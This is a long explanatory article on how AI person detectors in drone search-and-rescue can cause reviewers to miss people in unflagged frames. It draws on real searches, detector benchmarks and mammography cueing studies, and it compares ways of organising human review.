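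Selection can help in search and rescue because reviewers miss many people in a full review. Without marks, the Croatian reviewers found only 66% of people. With marks, they found an estimated 78% of the people the detector had marked. The detector marked 90% of people, so if the reviewers had looked only inside the boxes, they would have found about 70% of everyone. That is slightly more than in full review without marks and slightly less than the 72% they found in full review with marks. If the detector had marked fewer than about 85% of people, looking only at the boxes would have been worse than using no software.

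The Croatian detector was also much less selective than the medical software. The capsule software kept about 3% to 4% of frames, and the Ugandan detector kept about a quarter. The Croatian detector made nearly two false marks per frame, so it probably left few frames unflagged, and opening only the flagged ones would have saved little work.

High recall is harder to achieve in a rescue, because the team may be flying over a valley for the first time, with no labeled photographs of it and no time to make any. The capsule network, by contrast, learned from 158,235 frames taken by the same kind of camera in the same organ. Researchers trained and tested the Ugandan detector on photographs from the same survey. For the Ivory Coast survey, Delplanque and colleagues retrained the Ugandan detector on images from the new park. *Overhead Wildlife Locator (OWL)* (2026) identifies labeling training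 images as the main obstacle to extending these surveys.

Repeated views also help less in drone searches than in colon scans. The Croatian drones' successive photographs overlap by 40%, so about two thirds of the ground appears in two photographs and one third in only one, ignoring any overlap between neighboring flight lines. A second photograph does little if the same branch hides the person in both. In colon scans, radiologists usually have two very different views, one with the patient lying face up and one face down. Iussich and colleagues found in 2013 that radiologists were less likely to miss polyps visible in both.

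A missing person is usually alone, whereas lesions and animals often occur in groups. The 105 patients with lesions in Spada's trial averaged 3.5 each. The software discarded two lesions completely, but it kept at least one important lesion for every patient. Similarly, if a detector detects each animal half the time, independently of the others, it will flag a photograph of ten animals 99.9% of the time but a photograph of one animal only half the time. Large herds can therefore raise the share of animals that a survey finds, even if the detector often misses solitary ones.

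An ecologist whose software misses 2% of the antelope still has a useful population estimate. But a team searching for one person will not see them if the software selects no photograph that shows them, and that person may be the kind the detector is most likely to miss.

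## What real searches and detector tests show

Published accounts of three drone searches describe how people used the images a detector selected. Polish rescuers found a man alive in 2021 by checking the software's marks, and Italian rescuers found a body that way in 2025. In 2023, researchers who helped look for Patricia Wu-Murad in Japan found no sign of her. None of the accounts describes anyone reviewing all the frames the software left unflagged.

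| Search | Frames processed | What the software selected | Human review of unflagged frames | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beskid Niski, Poland, 2021 | 782 | 81 marks | None described | Man found alive |
| Nara, Japan, 2023 | 18,759 | 5,234, 1,522 and 1,377 frames in three runs | Drone teams viewed an unstated share of the imagery | Not found |
| Monviso, Italy, 2025 | About 2,600 | Number not published | None described | Body found |

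### How the three teams reviewed their images

The Polish search is the best documented. *First Successful Rescue of a Lost Person Using the Human Detection System*, by Niedzielski, Jurecka and colleagues, describes how mountain rescuers looked for a 65-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease who had recently had a stroke. Three of the five authors work for the company that makes the detector, SARUAV, and the other two are mountain rescuers.

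The rescuers took 910 photographs on five flights and ran the SARUAV software on 782 of them. The other 128 were from the first flight, although a later flight covered some of the same ground. SARUAV shows its marks as pins on a map, with a close-up of each object for an analyst to accept or reject. The analysts spent just over six minutes on all 81 marks, less than five seconds each. As described, this was flagged-only review, because the procedure has no step where anyone opens the photographs without marks.

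The man appeared in three photographs, and the software marked him in all three. The company recommends enough overlap for a spot in the middle of the flight area to appear in a dozen or more photographs. He was therefore probably near the edge of the area or hidden from most angles, which gave the software fewer chances to find him than the recommended overlap should provide.

The longest delay came after the software had processed the photographs. The drone photographed the man at about 1:30 pm, and the rescuers started the software at 1:50. The analyst stopped checking the software's marks, resumed only after 6 pm, and confirmed the man's position at 6:21. Two people could have looked through all 782 photographs in less than two and a half hours at 22 seconds per photograph, the pace of the Croatian rescuers who worked with marks.

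In ten test flights, the software marked 67 of 70 people (96%) in at least one photograph. With so few people, the true rate in similar conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 88% to 99%. Much of the woodland in the tests had no leaves. The real search was also fairly easy for a detector in one respect, because Murphy and Manzini describe the man as in an open area and in a normal posture.

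The Japanese imagery suited a detector less well. Manzini and Murphy (2023) report in *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR* that the drone teams collected 128 photographs and 243 videos, many of them in steep, dense forest. The researchers took two frames per second of video and judged it impractical to inspect all the resulting images by hand.

They first used software that marks unusual colors. It would have marked something in almost every image, so they discarded images with more than four clusters of unusual pixels, as well as those with none. This rule could discard an image in which the software had marked the missing person if the scene contained enough other odd-colored objects.

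The researchers also ran an early and a later version of a person detector trained on HERIDAL, the Croatian group's collection of aerial photographs. At least 10,626 images, or 57%, were not selected in any of the three runs, even assuming that no image was selected more than once. The researchers passed four images to the search teams that contained something they could not explain, but none appeared to show a person.

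A full review may have been less impractical than the number of images suggests. At two frames per second, the videos lasted about 2.6 hours in total, so one person could have watched them in an afternoon, though without studying each scene as carefully as a still photograph allows. Murphy and Manzini don't say how much of the imagery the drone teams viewed during the search. A complete review might still have found nothing, because the drones seem to have covered only a small part of the area.

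Rescuers were searching Monviso, a mountain in the Italian Alps, for Nicola Ivaldo, a surgeon who had disappeared in September 2024. Explorersweb's *AI Solves the Mystery of Missing Italian Climber* reports that two drones photographed 183 hectares of the north face in five hours in July 2025. Software then searched the photographs for colors and shapes that looked out of place, and flagged a few red pixels. According to NDTV's *Hiker Missing For Nearly A Year Found After AI Spots His Helmet*, drone pilot Saverio Isola and colleagues flew back to check the pixels and found that they were Ivaldo's helmet, which he was still wearing.

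NDTV mentions a series of "suspicious spots" without giving a number. Knutsson (2025), in *AI drone finds missing hiker's remains in mountains after 10 months*, writes that the software analyzed the photographs instead of experts scanning them manually. If so, the team probably reviewed only what the software flagged, at least until it found the helmet.

Several reports say that people would have needed weeks or months to inspect the photographs. At one to three minutes each, 2,600 photographs would take 43 to 130 hours, which is one to three weeks of full-time work for one person or a day or two for ten people. The software saved a great deal of work, but people could have reviewed every photograph in a search for someone who had been missing for ten months.

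### Why successful searches cannot measure the risk

Each success shows that a detector marked one person and that someone checked the mark, but it is weak evidence of how many people the detector would miss. News reports rarely cover searches in which the software found nothing, so ten published successes could come from ten searches with a perfect detector or from a hundred searches with one that marked a tenth of the people in its images.

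Counting failed searches does not show how often detectors miss people. When Murphy and Manzini wrote about the Japanese search in 2023, they knew of only three real searches that had used computer vision, and only the Polish one had found the missing person. But a search can fail because the person was never in the imagery, because trees hid them from any camera, because the software did not mark them, or because a reviewer rejected a correct mark. Only the software's failure to mark the person is a detector miss, and a team that has not found the person usually cannot tell which of these happened.

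A couple and their five-year-old daughter disappeared on a hike in Siberia in September 2025. Volunteers have since taken more than 90,000 drone photographs, which a neural network analyzed before a "viewing and analysis group" did, according to Российская газета's *Нейросеть проанализировала более 90 тысяч снимков с поисков Усольцевых* (2026). The article does not say whether the group viewed every photograph or only those the network selected. If the family is in a photograph that nobody opened, the search records will look the same as if every photograph showed empty forest.

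A miss of this kind would come to light only if someone found the person by other means and the team had kept a photograph showing the person. Someone would then have to check whether the software had marked that photograph. No published case appears to document all of these steps.

Drones also took part in the unsuccessful 2024 search on Monviso. If they photographed the channel where Ivaldo lay, checking those images could show whether reviewers or software had overlooked the helmet. None of the reports mentions such a check.

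In 2023, a mountain rescue team from the Lake District in England helped search for Charlie Kelly, who had gone missing in Glen Etive in Scotland. The BBC's *New search technology leads to discovery of body* describes how the team's software marked unusually colored clusters of pixels, which rescuers then viewed, and how they found Kelly's body. The Herdwick's *Lake District Mountain Rescue Developed Drone Tech Assists In Scottish Highlands Search* (2023) reports that ground teams had already searched that area at least twice and passed within 50 meters of the body. Those misses became known only because the drone team later found Kelly.

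The Glen Etive team may have had a second chance to notice anything its software missed. According to grough's *rescuers reveal how new drone technology helped find body* (2023), rescuers can view the software's marks while on the hill, then analyze the photographs further elsewhere to be more confident about the areas they have searched. The article does not specify whether this includes photographs without marks.

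The closest thing to a record of unflagged misses comes from a real search in Japan, where Manzini and Murphy found that their detector routinely failed to mark search team members whom they recognized in the images. On HERIDAL test images, the later version had found 84% to 91% of people, depending on the scoring method. The researchers used a stricter threshold on the search imagery than in the test, which may explain some of the difference. They don't report how many team members it missed, so nobody can calculate its recall in the field.

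*Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, the study that found low recall for still people, also summarizes work by Nathan and colleagues on color photographs from a police search, taken from about 300 meters above a forest. A modern person-detector failed on them, and fewer than 3.5% of the marks from anomaly-detection programs were correct. This test used stored images, so it does not document rescuers missing someone because they had opened only the flagged frames.

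### Detector recall in smoke, rain and poor light

Because searches leave few records of misses, the best evidence on detector recall comes from photographs in which researchers know where the people are. *AegisBench* tests three detectors of different designs on HERIDAL and on SARD, a collection of frames from drone video of actors playing lost or injured people. It adds nine simulated conditions to the images, each at three strengths. The detectors keep the thresholds that worked best on clear images, because a rescue team would not know how to adjust them during a search.

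The table shows the range of recall across the three detectors, with the strongest version of each condition.

| Condition | HERIDAL | SARD |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 74.5–79.2% | 87.9–89.1% |
| Smoke | 14.8–40.7% | 30.3–39.1% |
| Dust | 7.1–10.4% | 5.0–16.0% |
| Muddy floodwater | 2.4–16.3% | 7.4–19.1% |
| Rain | 0.3–5.6% | 77.8–85.5% |
| Low light | 0% | 0% |

Even in clear conditions, the detectors missed more than a fifth of the people in the HERIDAL photographs. These figures count each appearance of a person separately, so they can't be compared directly with SARUAV's 96%, which counts a person as found if the software marks them in at least one photograph.

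Overlapping photographs help little when a condition such as low light affects all of them. The strongest low-light setting in *AegisBench* leaves about a twentieth of the original light, which the paper compares to dim dusk. None of the detectors found anyone at that setting. Lowering the detection threshold would not have helped, because a measure that covers all possible thresholds also fell to almost zero.

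Results like the rain figures can depend heavily on the design of the test. The simulated streaks grow with the size of the image, and HERIDAL photographs are much larger than SARD frames. Most people take up a similar number of pixels in both, so the streaks are far larger relative to the people in HERIDAL. The difference between the two datasets therefore does not show that rain is a greater problem for drones flying high.

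One of the detectors, trained on SARD, did about as poorly on real low-light photographs as on simulated ones. It found 2 of the 759 people in 300 drone photographs taken at dusk or at night. Adding artificially darkened images to its training data raised its recall under the strongest simulated low light from zero to 19%, but the retrained detector still found only 4 of the 759 people in the real photographs.

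However, these photographs showed artificially lit city scenes, and the detector had been trained on images of people in open terrain. It might have missed many of the same people in daylight, but *AegisBench* has no daytime comparison. *AegisBench* also applies its simulated conditions one at a time, whereas a flood at night could combine darkness, rain and muddy water.

Detectors may also do worse in locations outside their training data. *Aerial Person Detection* tested a standard detector on HERIDAL photographs from such locations. At a threshold meant to allow 0.5 false alarms per frame, the detector found 45% of people and made 0.87 false alarms per frame. A team that chose this threshold to limit its workload would have had more marks to check than it expected.

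Ordinary benchmarks can hide this. In the modified release of HERIDAL used for that study, 66 of the 103 test images were exact copies of training images. The researchers removed these copies before running their own test. They make no claim about other releases, and *AegisBench* used the official test set.

### Why a frame with no marks looks searched

*AegisBench* argues that these failures are silent. As conditions get worse, a detector mostly stops drawing boxes around people, and the boxes it still draws are usually in the right place. A reviewer can see that a box on a rock is wrong, but a frame without boxes looks the same whether the ground is empty or the detector missed everyone on it. A reviewer who sees only the boxes therefore does not catch the error.

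The argument applies most directly to flagged-only review. A reviewer who opens every frame can see that a photograph is dark or full of smoke, and can search it more carefully or distrust the software. A team also knows when it is flying at dusk. In these conditions, people can tell that misses are likely even though nothing alerts them to each one.

Detectors can miss people whose clothing matches the ground. For *Aerial Person Detection*, a drone pilot filmed one person who stayed still in four poses, from heights of 30 to 117 meters. When the person wore earth tones, each detector's 16 most likely locations for a person included them in at most 7.5% of frames. For a walking person filmed from 117 meters, the best figure was 92%. The test involved only one site and a few clips, but a motionless person in dull clothes is a realistic target for a rescue team.

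*AegisBench* included no human reviewers, so it doesn't show how many of the missed people a full review would have found. One result suggests that reviewers could have found some of them. At the mildest low-light setting, which leaves a third of the light, one detector found none of the people in the HERIDAL photographs, but another found 45% of them, so some were still visible. At the darkest setting, human reviewers might also have missed most people.

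### Whether a team has time to open every frame

Experts disagree about whether AI processes images more accurately than people. In Axios' *Lost in the wild?* (2025), David Kovar of the US National Association for Search and Rescue says that AI can be both faster and more accurate. In their NDTV article on flood searches, Murphy and Manzini write that AI is far faster but not more accurate.

The disagreement depends partly on which errors count. The Croatian detector found more people than unaided rescuers did but made far more false alarms. Flood victims are harder to detect because they may be underwater, covered in mud or tangled in debris, and developers have no suitable photographs of them for training.

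Murphy and Manzini therefore want people to judge the images that software ranks highest. The software could look for piles of debris large enough to hide a body, or for artificial colors, straight lines and right angles, which often appear near victims, so it would not have to recognize the body itself. In the first hours, this would help a team decide where to look. Later, it could help confirm that ground teams had not missed any places worth checking.

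They warn against simply setting the software to mark more places in the hope of missing nobody, because too many false marks would overload the reviewers or send ground teams through mud and debris for nothing. But people who judge only the high-ranked images cannot correct the software's misses.

Searchers would find a victim in a low-ranked image only if they kept going through the list, and they may not have time. Niedzielski and colleagues cite research from Virginia in which 46% of people with Alzheimer's who had been missing for more than 24 hours were dead when searchers reached them. A team would need about 22 people working without a break to inspect 8,000 flood images in six hours at one minute each. At that pace, one person would need 1,500 hours to inspect the 90,000 Siberian photographs. *AegisBench* acknowledges that, in a wide-area search, the alternative to a detector is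 often no coverage at all.

A team that cannot open every image has to choose which to open first. In an invented example, a flood victim appears in one of 8,000 images, and the software flags 400 images. One reviewer has six hours, enough to open 720 images at 30 seconds each. If the reviewer chooses images at random, the chance of opening the one with the victim is 9%. If the reviewer opens the 400 flagged images first and then 320 others at random, the chance depends on the detector's recall.

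| Detector recall | Chance of opening the right image, flagged images first |
|---|---|
| 80% | 81% |
| 50% | 52% |
| 5% | 9% |
| 0% | 4% |

Opening flagged images first is better than choosing at random whenever the detector's recall is higher than the share of images it flags, which is 5% in this example. Even a detector that misses half of all victims therefore makes a large difference. One that finds nobody, like those in the simulated dusk, is worse than choosing at random, because the reviewer spends more than half of the six hours on false alarms.

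Time pressure is severe when the missing person may still be alive, but Murphy and Manzini point out that private searches like the one in Japan usually begin after the authorities have concluded that the person is dead. In those searches, reviewers can open the flagged images first and work through the rest over the following days or weeks.

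## Changes to marks, timing and checks that have been tested

Opening the flagged photographs first helps a team see the most promising ones early, but it doesn't make reviewers less likely to overlook an unmarked person in a photograph they have opened. To prevent such misses, researchers have tried changing when marks appear, what people know about the software, and how the marks look. Most of these experiments used mammograms or artificial images, and many of the participants had no medical training.

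### Marks shown after a first search

Kunar compared the timing of marks directly in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022). In each session, students searched 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer that Kunar had pasted in. Simulated software put a box around the cancer on 60 of those images, put one in the wrong place on 20, and left the other 20 unmarked. It also put a box on a quarter of the normal images.

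In one experiment, 20 students saw the boxes from the start in one session. In another, they answered without boxes and then chose whether to see the image again with them. They asked for the boxes on only 34% of images. With optional boxes, they had a lower false alarm rate (17% vs. 30%) but missed more cancers (32% vs. 26%). The extra misses came mainly from images where the box was correct but students often never saw it.

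In a second experiment, the boxes always appeared after the student's first answer, and the student then answered again. Students missed 21% of cancers this way and 29% when the boxes were there from the start, with no significant difference in false alarms.

Nearly all of this improvement seems to have come from images with a box in the wrong place. When the cancer had no box, searching first made no significant difference, but an experiment with 20 students and 20 such cancers could have missed a modest effect.

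Kunar suggests that a late, misplaced box made students think the software had noticed something they had overlooked, so they changed their answer to "present". The second answer took about half a second, compared with 1.3 seconds for the first, which indicates that they did not search again. But if so, late boxes should also have caused more false alarms on normal images, and they did not. A simpler explanation is that more students found the cancer in the first search, before there was a box to distract them. Students never had to point to the cancer, so the data can't show which explanation is right.

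However, students missed 11% of correctly boxed cancers when the box came late and 6% when it was there from the start, perhaps because they were reluctant to abandon their first answer. By the break-even formula given earlier, these extra misses would cancel the benefit of late boxes once the detector's recall reached somewhere between 75% and 85%. The range is wide because the 21% and 29% could be plain averages across the three kinds of image or averages weighted by how often each kind occurred. The simulated software's recall was 60%, but with a much better detector, people might find more cancers if the boxes were there from the start.

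Du-Crow and colleagues had worried that people search less carefully when they know marks will follow. Kunar replies that second-look review still gave the best results. It did better than boxes shown from the start, but neither experiment included a session without software, so the experiments don't show whether second-look review fully removes the harm to uncued targets.

For drone photographs, delaying the marks should help most when the missing person shares a frame with a false mark, which would usually be the case with a detector like the Croatian one. The delay would make no difference in frames where the software marks nothing.

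It is less clear whether radiologists would respond to timing as these students did. Zheng, Swensson and colleagues (2004), in *Detection and classification performance levels of mammographic masses*, varied the conditions under which readers saw marks. Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024), in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, cite that work as evidence that clinicians miss more cancers when software leaves them unmarked. Grantome lists a research plan to compare marks shown before reading with marks shown after an unaided reading. The study would have used four simulated detectors with different recall and false alarm rates. This kind of design is needed to find out when delaying the marks stops being worthwhile.

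### Asking about one spot at a time

Software can also show its findings only when a reader asks about a particular spot. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* describes a workstation on which readers select a spot and see the software's finding there, if it has one, with a rating of how likely the spot is to be malignant. The experiment used nine readers, four of them screening radiologists, and 120 cases, 40 of which contained a cancer that the original screening had missed.

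This kind of system cannot draw a reader's eyes to a harmless spot, but it also cannot reveal a target the reader has not noticed. It should therefore help most when people see the target but misjudge it. AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts* reports that Hupse and colleagues studied an interactive system because they thought radiologists often miss masses by misinterpreting them. They found it more effective than automatic marks.

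Kunar points out that targets were common in that study and that readers saw some mammograms more than once, which could have improved their search. The readers also used the interactive marks sparingly. In the 2020 letter search by Drew and colleagues, where interactive marks did not cause participants to miss more uncued targets, participants earned points for good results and so had more reason to ask for help.

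A drone reviewer who can't tell whether a shape is a person or a stone could benefit from selecting it and seeing a score. But the reviewer has to notice the shape first, and may miss a person who occupies only a few dozen pixels at the edge of a large photograph.

Another approach is to help people decide when they have searched enough. *Attention allocation aid for visual search* (Deza, Peters and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that managed how long people spent on each simulated aerial image, using eye tracking and measurements of how well people detect targets in different parts of their vision. The system made the search more efficient without reducing accuracy. Because it relies on eye tracking and not on a target detector, a similar tool could in principle warn a reviewer who has looked only at the boxes. That use would need its own test, and a volunteer at a base camp is unlikely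 to have an eye tracker.

### Warnings, messages and stated accuracy

A mild warning about the software seems to have little effect. In the first experiment in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, half of the 40 participants read that the marks greatly help people find cancers. The others read that the marks would likely make them miss a cancer if used incorrectly. The two groups made similar errors.

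Kunar and Watson then gave participants a stronger warning and told them to ignore the marks. When half the images contained a mass, participants with this warning missed fewer masses that lay outside a misplaced box, and they still benefited from correct boxes. When only 10% of the images contained a mass, they made fewer false alarms but missed as many masses as participants without the warning. The second result is more relevant to a search, where almost every frame is empty.

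Telling people exactly how accurate the software is can also backfire. For the 2024 experiment, Kunar and colleagues recruited 645 people online. Each looked at 200 mammograms, 12 of which contained a cancer. The software marked 33%, 67% or 83% of the cancers, depending on the group. Half of the groups using the software were told this figure in advance. Another group worked without software.

Knowing what percentage of the cancers the software marked made little difference to how many cancers people missed, but those who knew it made more false alarms when it was 33% or 67%. They were also worse overall at telling cancers from normal images. At 83%, knowing the percentage made no difference to false alarms.

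Kunar and colleagues conclude that transparency impaired decisions, and suggest that it may have led people to trust the software too much. They also raise the possibility that people disregarded the software, which could explain why those who knew that it marked only 33% or 67% of cancers performed much like the group with no software. If so, they missed the benefit that uninformed users got from it.

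The stated figure also gave users only the software's recall, not its precision. Even the software with 83% recall put boxes on 47 normal images and one wrong spot in an image with a cancer, so only 10 of its 58 boxes, or 17%, were right. A person who mistook 83% for the chance that a box was correct would have trusted the boxes far too much. This mistake can't explain the whole result, though, because it should have caused the most trouble at 83%.

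The published miss rates combine marked and unmarked cancers, so they do not show whether knowing the accuracy figure made people search unmarked areas more carefully. With the best software, each participant saw only two cancers without a correct box. The experiment is therefore a reason not to assume that an accuracy figure will protect a rescue team. It does not show that telling reviewers about specific weaknesses, such as a tendency to miss targets under trees, would be harmful.

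A message about the whole image can influence people even without a box. Patterson and Kunar ran four experiments, with 36 to 39 people in each, in which a message appeared beside every mammogram the software flagged as suspicious. Cancer appeared on 30 of the 300 images. The software correctly flagged 20 of those 30, but it also flagged 90 normal images.

| Message on suspicious images | Message on other images |
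|---|---|
| "Cancer Present" | None |
| "Cancer Likely" | None |
| "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

Participants missed the fewest cancers overall when suspicious images were marked "Cancer Present" and the rest had no message. The four versions did not differ significantly in false alarms. The gap in misses between cancers with and without a warning was larger when every image had a verdict.

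A drone program that labels a frame "no person detected", much as the PRAIM software labelled examinations "normal", might therefore do more harm than one that displays nothing. Patterson and Kunar did not test a group without messages, so their experiments rank the four versions but do not show whether any was better than no software.

A small gap in misses between cued and uncued targets is also a poor goal by itself, because reviewers can close it by ignoring correct warnings. When some images carried the message "Cancer Likely", people missed more of the cancers that had a warning than of those that did not. They showed no sign of taking the absence of a warning to mean there was no cancer, but they missed more cancers overall than with the definite message. Patterson and Kunar could not explain this result.

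### Marks that show confidence

An ordinary detector draws the same box whether its score is just above the threshold or close to the maximum. If the score is just below the threshold, it draws nothing. Graded marks vary with the score, so a doubtful object can receive a faint mark instead of none.

In *Analog Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) information can be more effective than binary marks* (2016), Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe compared marks that varied with the strength of the software's signal with marks that all looked the same. Non-experts searched artificial images in which color gave them an unreliable clue about each item. The simulated software had a separate clue that they could not see. People generally did better with the varying marks, and the advantage was similar for rare and common targets.

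Kneusel and Mozer's experiment with satellite images is closer to a drone search. Their program highlighted areas of the image more strongly where its confidence was higher. People found 70.7% of the targets with this graded highlighting, 62.8% with boxes and 43.9% with neither.

Boxes did not measurably reduce detection of the targets to which the software gave low confidence, the ones most likely to have no box. This is evidence against the idea that boxes always make people overlook what lies outside them. It fits the second experiment by Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe, in which marks narrowed the search without measurably increasing misses. But people without highlighting found fewer than half of all the targets. They may have found so few of the low-confidence ones that boxes could not have reduced the number much, and a small reduction could have gone undetected.

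Breast screening software has also used graded marks. In a study by Gilbert and colleagues, marks were larger where the software calculated a higher likelihood of cancer, and readers called women back more often for larger marks on masses. But readers might have responded to the same spots without any marks, so this result alone does not show that size helped.

Low confidence scores can also mislead reviewers. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, low AI scores may have reassured readers about marked spots. If a drone detector gives a half-hidden hiker a score of 12 out of 100, a faint mark could draw the reviewer's attention to the hiker or lead the reviewer to dismiss the shape. In poor light, detectors' scores for real people can fall almost to zero, and graded marks then give the reviewer little information.

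### Known targets for testing people and software

Airports use threat image projection to check whether screeners find rare targets. The system inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, or displays an image of an entire fictional bag. After the screener searches the image as usual, the system reveals that the threat was fictional and records whether the screener found it. This gives screeners feedback they almost never get from real baggage and lets supervisors compare results over time.

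The same method could test reliance on marks, but only if some of the fictional threats have no mark and supervisors count those separately.

A rescue team can photograph volunteers at known positions, as the Croatian researchers did, and count how many the software marks. This measures detector recall without anyone reviewing the photographs, so no reviewer will send searchers after a volunteer. A test near the search area, at the same height and in the same light, would be more relevant than a benchmark from another country.

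The main difficulty is that measuring recall precisely takes many staged people. If the software flags 18 of 20, its measured recall is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 68% to 99%, and larger tests narrow that interval slowly.

| Staged people | Flagged | 95% interval for detector recall |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 68–99% |
| 50 | 45 | 78–97% |
| 100 | 90 | 82–95% |

In the illustrative calculations from the Croatian experiment, looking only at the boxes was worse than unaided review if detector recall fell below about 85%. Even a test in which the detector found 90 of 100 people would not quite rule out recall that low. A small test is more useful for revealing a very bad detector. If the software flags only eight of 20 people, the upper end of the confidence interval for recall is about 64%, so the team knows it can't treat unflagged frames as searched.

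Four volunteers could provide 20 positions by moving between flights. But if one of them wears a bright jacket, five of the 20 results depend on that jacket, so the true uncertainty would be greater than the table suggests. Volunteers would need to change clothes and poses as well as places, and some should lie still under branches. Search team members who happen to appear in the photographs, like those Manzini and Murphy's detector missed in Japan, can also serve as test targets. They are usually upright and moving, though, so a detector will probably find them more easily than an injured person.

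Adding photographs of staged people to practice sessions could also help train reviewers. Software could paste cut-out figures onto empty frames at less cost, much as threat image projection does. A pasted figure may have edges or lighting that make it unnaturally easy to detect, so it is a weaker test of the software than a real person on the ground. No published test appears to show whether either method makes drone reviewers search unmarked areas more carefully.

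### Sampling the frames that software leaves out

A team could also inspect a random sample of the unflagged frames. Factories check products this way, and the method works for aerial wildlife surveys too. Suppose the unflagged frames contain 300 animals. Analysts who read a tenth of those frames and detect 66% of the animals in them will find about 20, enough for a rough estimate of how many the software has missed.

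Finding one missing person is much harder. If the person is visible in only one unflagged frame, a random tenth of those frames has a 10% chance of including it. Reviewers' recall without marks was 66% in the Croatian experiment, which would make the chance of finding the person 0.10 × 0.66, or about 7%. The chance may be lower still, because people whom software misses tend to be harder for reviewers to find too. Unaided reviewers found one of the uncued people in that experiment 44% of the time, and at that rate the chance falls to about 4%.

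Finding nothing in the sample is also weak evidence that the person is not in the unflagged frames. In the earlier example, a team has reviewed every mark, and there is still a 15% chance that the person is in an unflagged frame. Searching a random tenth of those frames without success lowers that chance only to about 14%. Overlap between frames improves the odds of finding the person somewhat. If the person appears in three unflagged frames and the reviewer has an independent chance of finding them in each, sampling a tenth gives about a 19% chance of finding them.

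A team that wants to find the person should therefore choose frames by likelihood. If search planners are right that half of the remaining probability lies along a stream that takes up a tenth of the unflagged frames, reading those frames gives a 33% chance of finding a person who is in the unflagged set. This takes the same time as reading the random sample and is five times as likely to succeed.

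A team can still use a random sample of frames to check its software, because the frames may show other hikers or search team members whom the detector should have marked. Finding ten such people without boxes in 160 frames would be a strong reason to stop trusting the flagged set, even though none of them is the missing person. This check doesn't work in a remote valley with nobody else in view.

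### Arrangements for a rescue team

The time needed to review unmarked frames depends on how the team divides the work. In a hypothetical search, a drone takes 2,000 photographs and the software flags 400. The times below use the Croatian averages of 22 seconds per frame with marks and 29 seconds without. The times for the arrangement with a second look include another 22 seconds for each flagged frame.

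| Arrangement | Total reviewing time | Evidence from drone images |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged frames only | 2.4 hours | Used in searches, but no known comparison with full review |
| All frames, with marks from the start | 12.2 hours | The Croatian experiment |
| Flagged frames first, then the rest | 15.3 hours | No known test |
| Separate reviewers for flagged and unflagged frames | 15.3 hours | No known test |
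| Unaided look at every frame, then the marks | 18.6 hours | No known test |

A reviewer who looks at the flagged frames first finds marked people soonest. If the person is in a flagged frame, the reviewer reaches that frame after about 1.2 hours on average, compared with about eight hours in an unaided review in flight order.

The second stage is the weakness because it takes more than five times as long and gives the reviewer less reason to expect success. The closest evidence comes from the two CT colonography studies by Iussich and colleagues. A quick look at the rest of the scan helped in one study but not in the other.

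The Croatian results can illustrate how much a careful second stage might help. As before, this example assumes that reviewers find 78% of cued people and 19% of uncued people with marks, and 68% and 44% of the same groups without marks. It also assumes that a detector marks only 60% of people, and that a fifth of the uncued people share a frame with a false mark. A full review with marks would find about 54% of people. Reviewing the flagged frames first, then searching the rest as carefully as if there were no software, would find about 62%. If reviewers searched the unflagged frames as poorly as they searched outside the marks in flagged frames, the total would stay at 54%.

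Assigning a different reviewer to each set of frames could reduce fatigue in the second stage. One would finish the flagged frames in 2.4 hours, and the other would finish the rest in about 13. A second reviewer who does not know how the software sorted the frames might not assume that they are empty. But someone who sees thousands of frames without finding anyone may still slow down, lose concentration or begin to skim.

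Poller, Zheng and colleagues (2002) provide a small precedent in mammography. In *Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms*, one radiologist ignored the marked regions of 120 mammograms and searched everywhere else. The experiment varied how many abnormalities and how many harmless spots the software marked. One radiologist is too few to show how well the method would work for others, but the study is a useful example of dividing the search by area. When teams divide it by frame, nobody is specifically assigned to find an unmarked person beside a marked rock.

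With a detector like the Croatian one, that omission would be serious, because about five frames in six could have a false mark, leaving the second reviewer only a sixth of the frames to search. Giving the second reviewer every frame with the marks hidden would cover both kinds of uncued target. In the invented search, this would take 18.6 hours in total, the same as an unaided look followed by a look with the marks, but the two reviewers could work at the same time.

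A lone reviewer can get part of the same protection by looking at each flagged frame first without the boxes and then with them, and leaving the unflagged frames until last. The total is again 18.6 hours, but the reviewer finishes the flagged frames after 5.7 hours. This order keeps the benefit Kunar found for misplaced marks and puts the most promising photographs first. However, the reviewer would know that every frame in the first batch contained a mark, and might search those frames harder and the second batch less.
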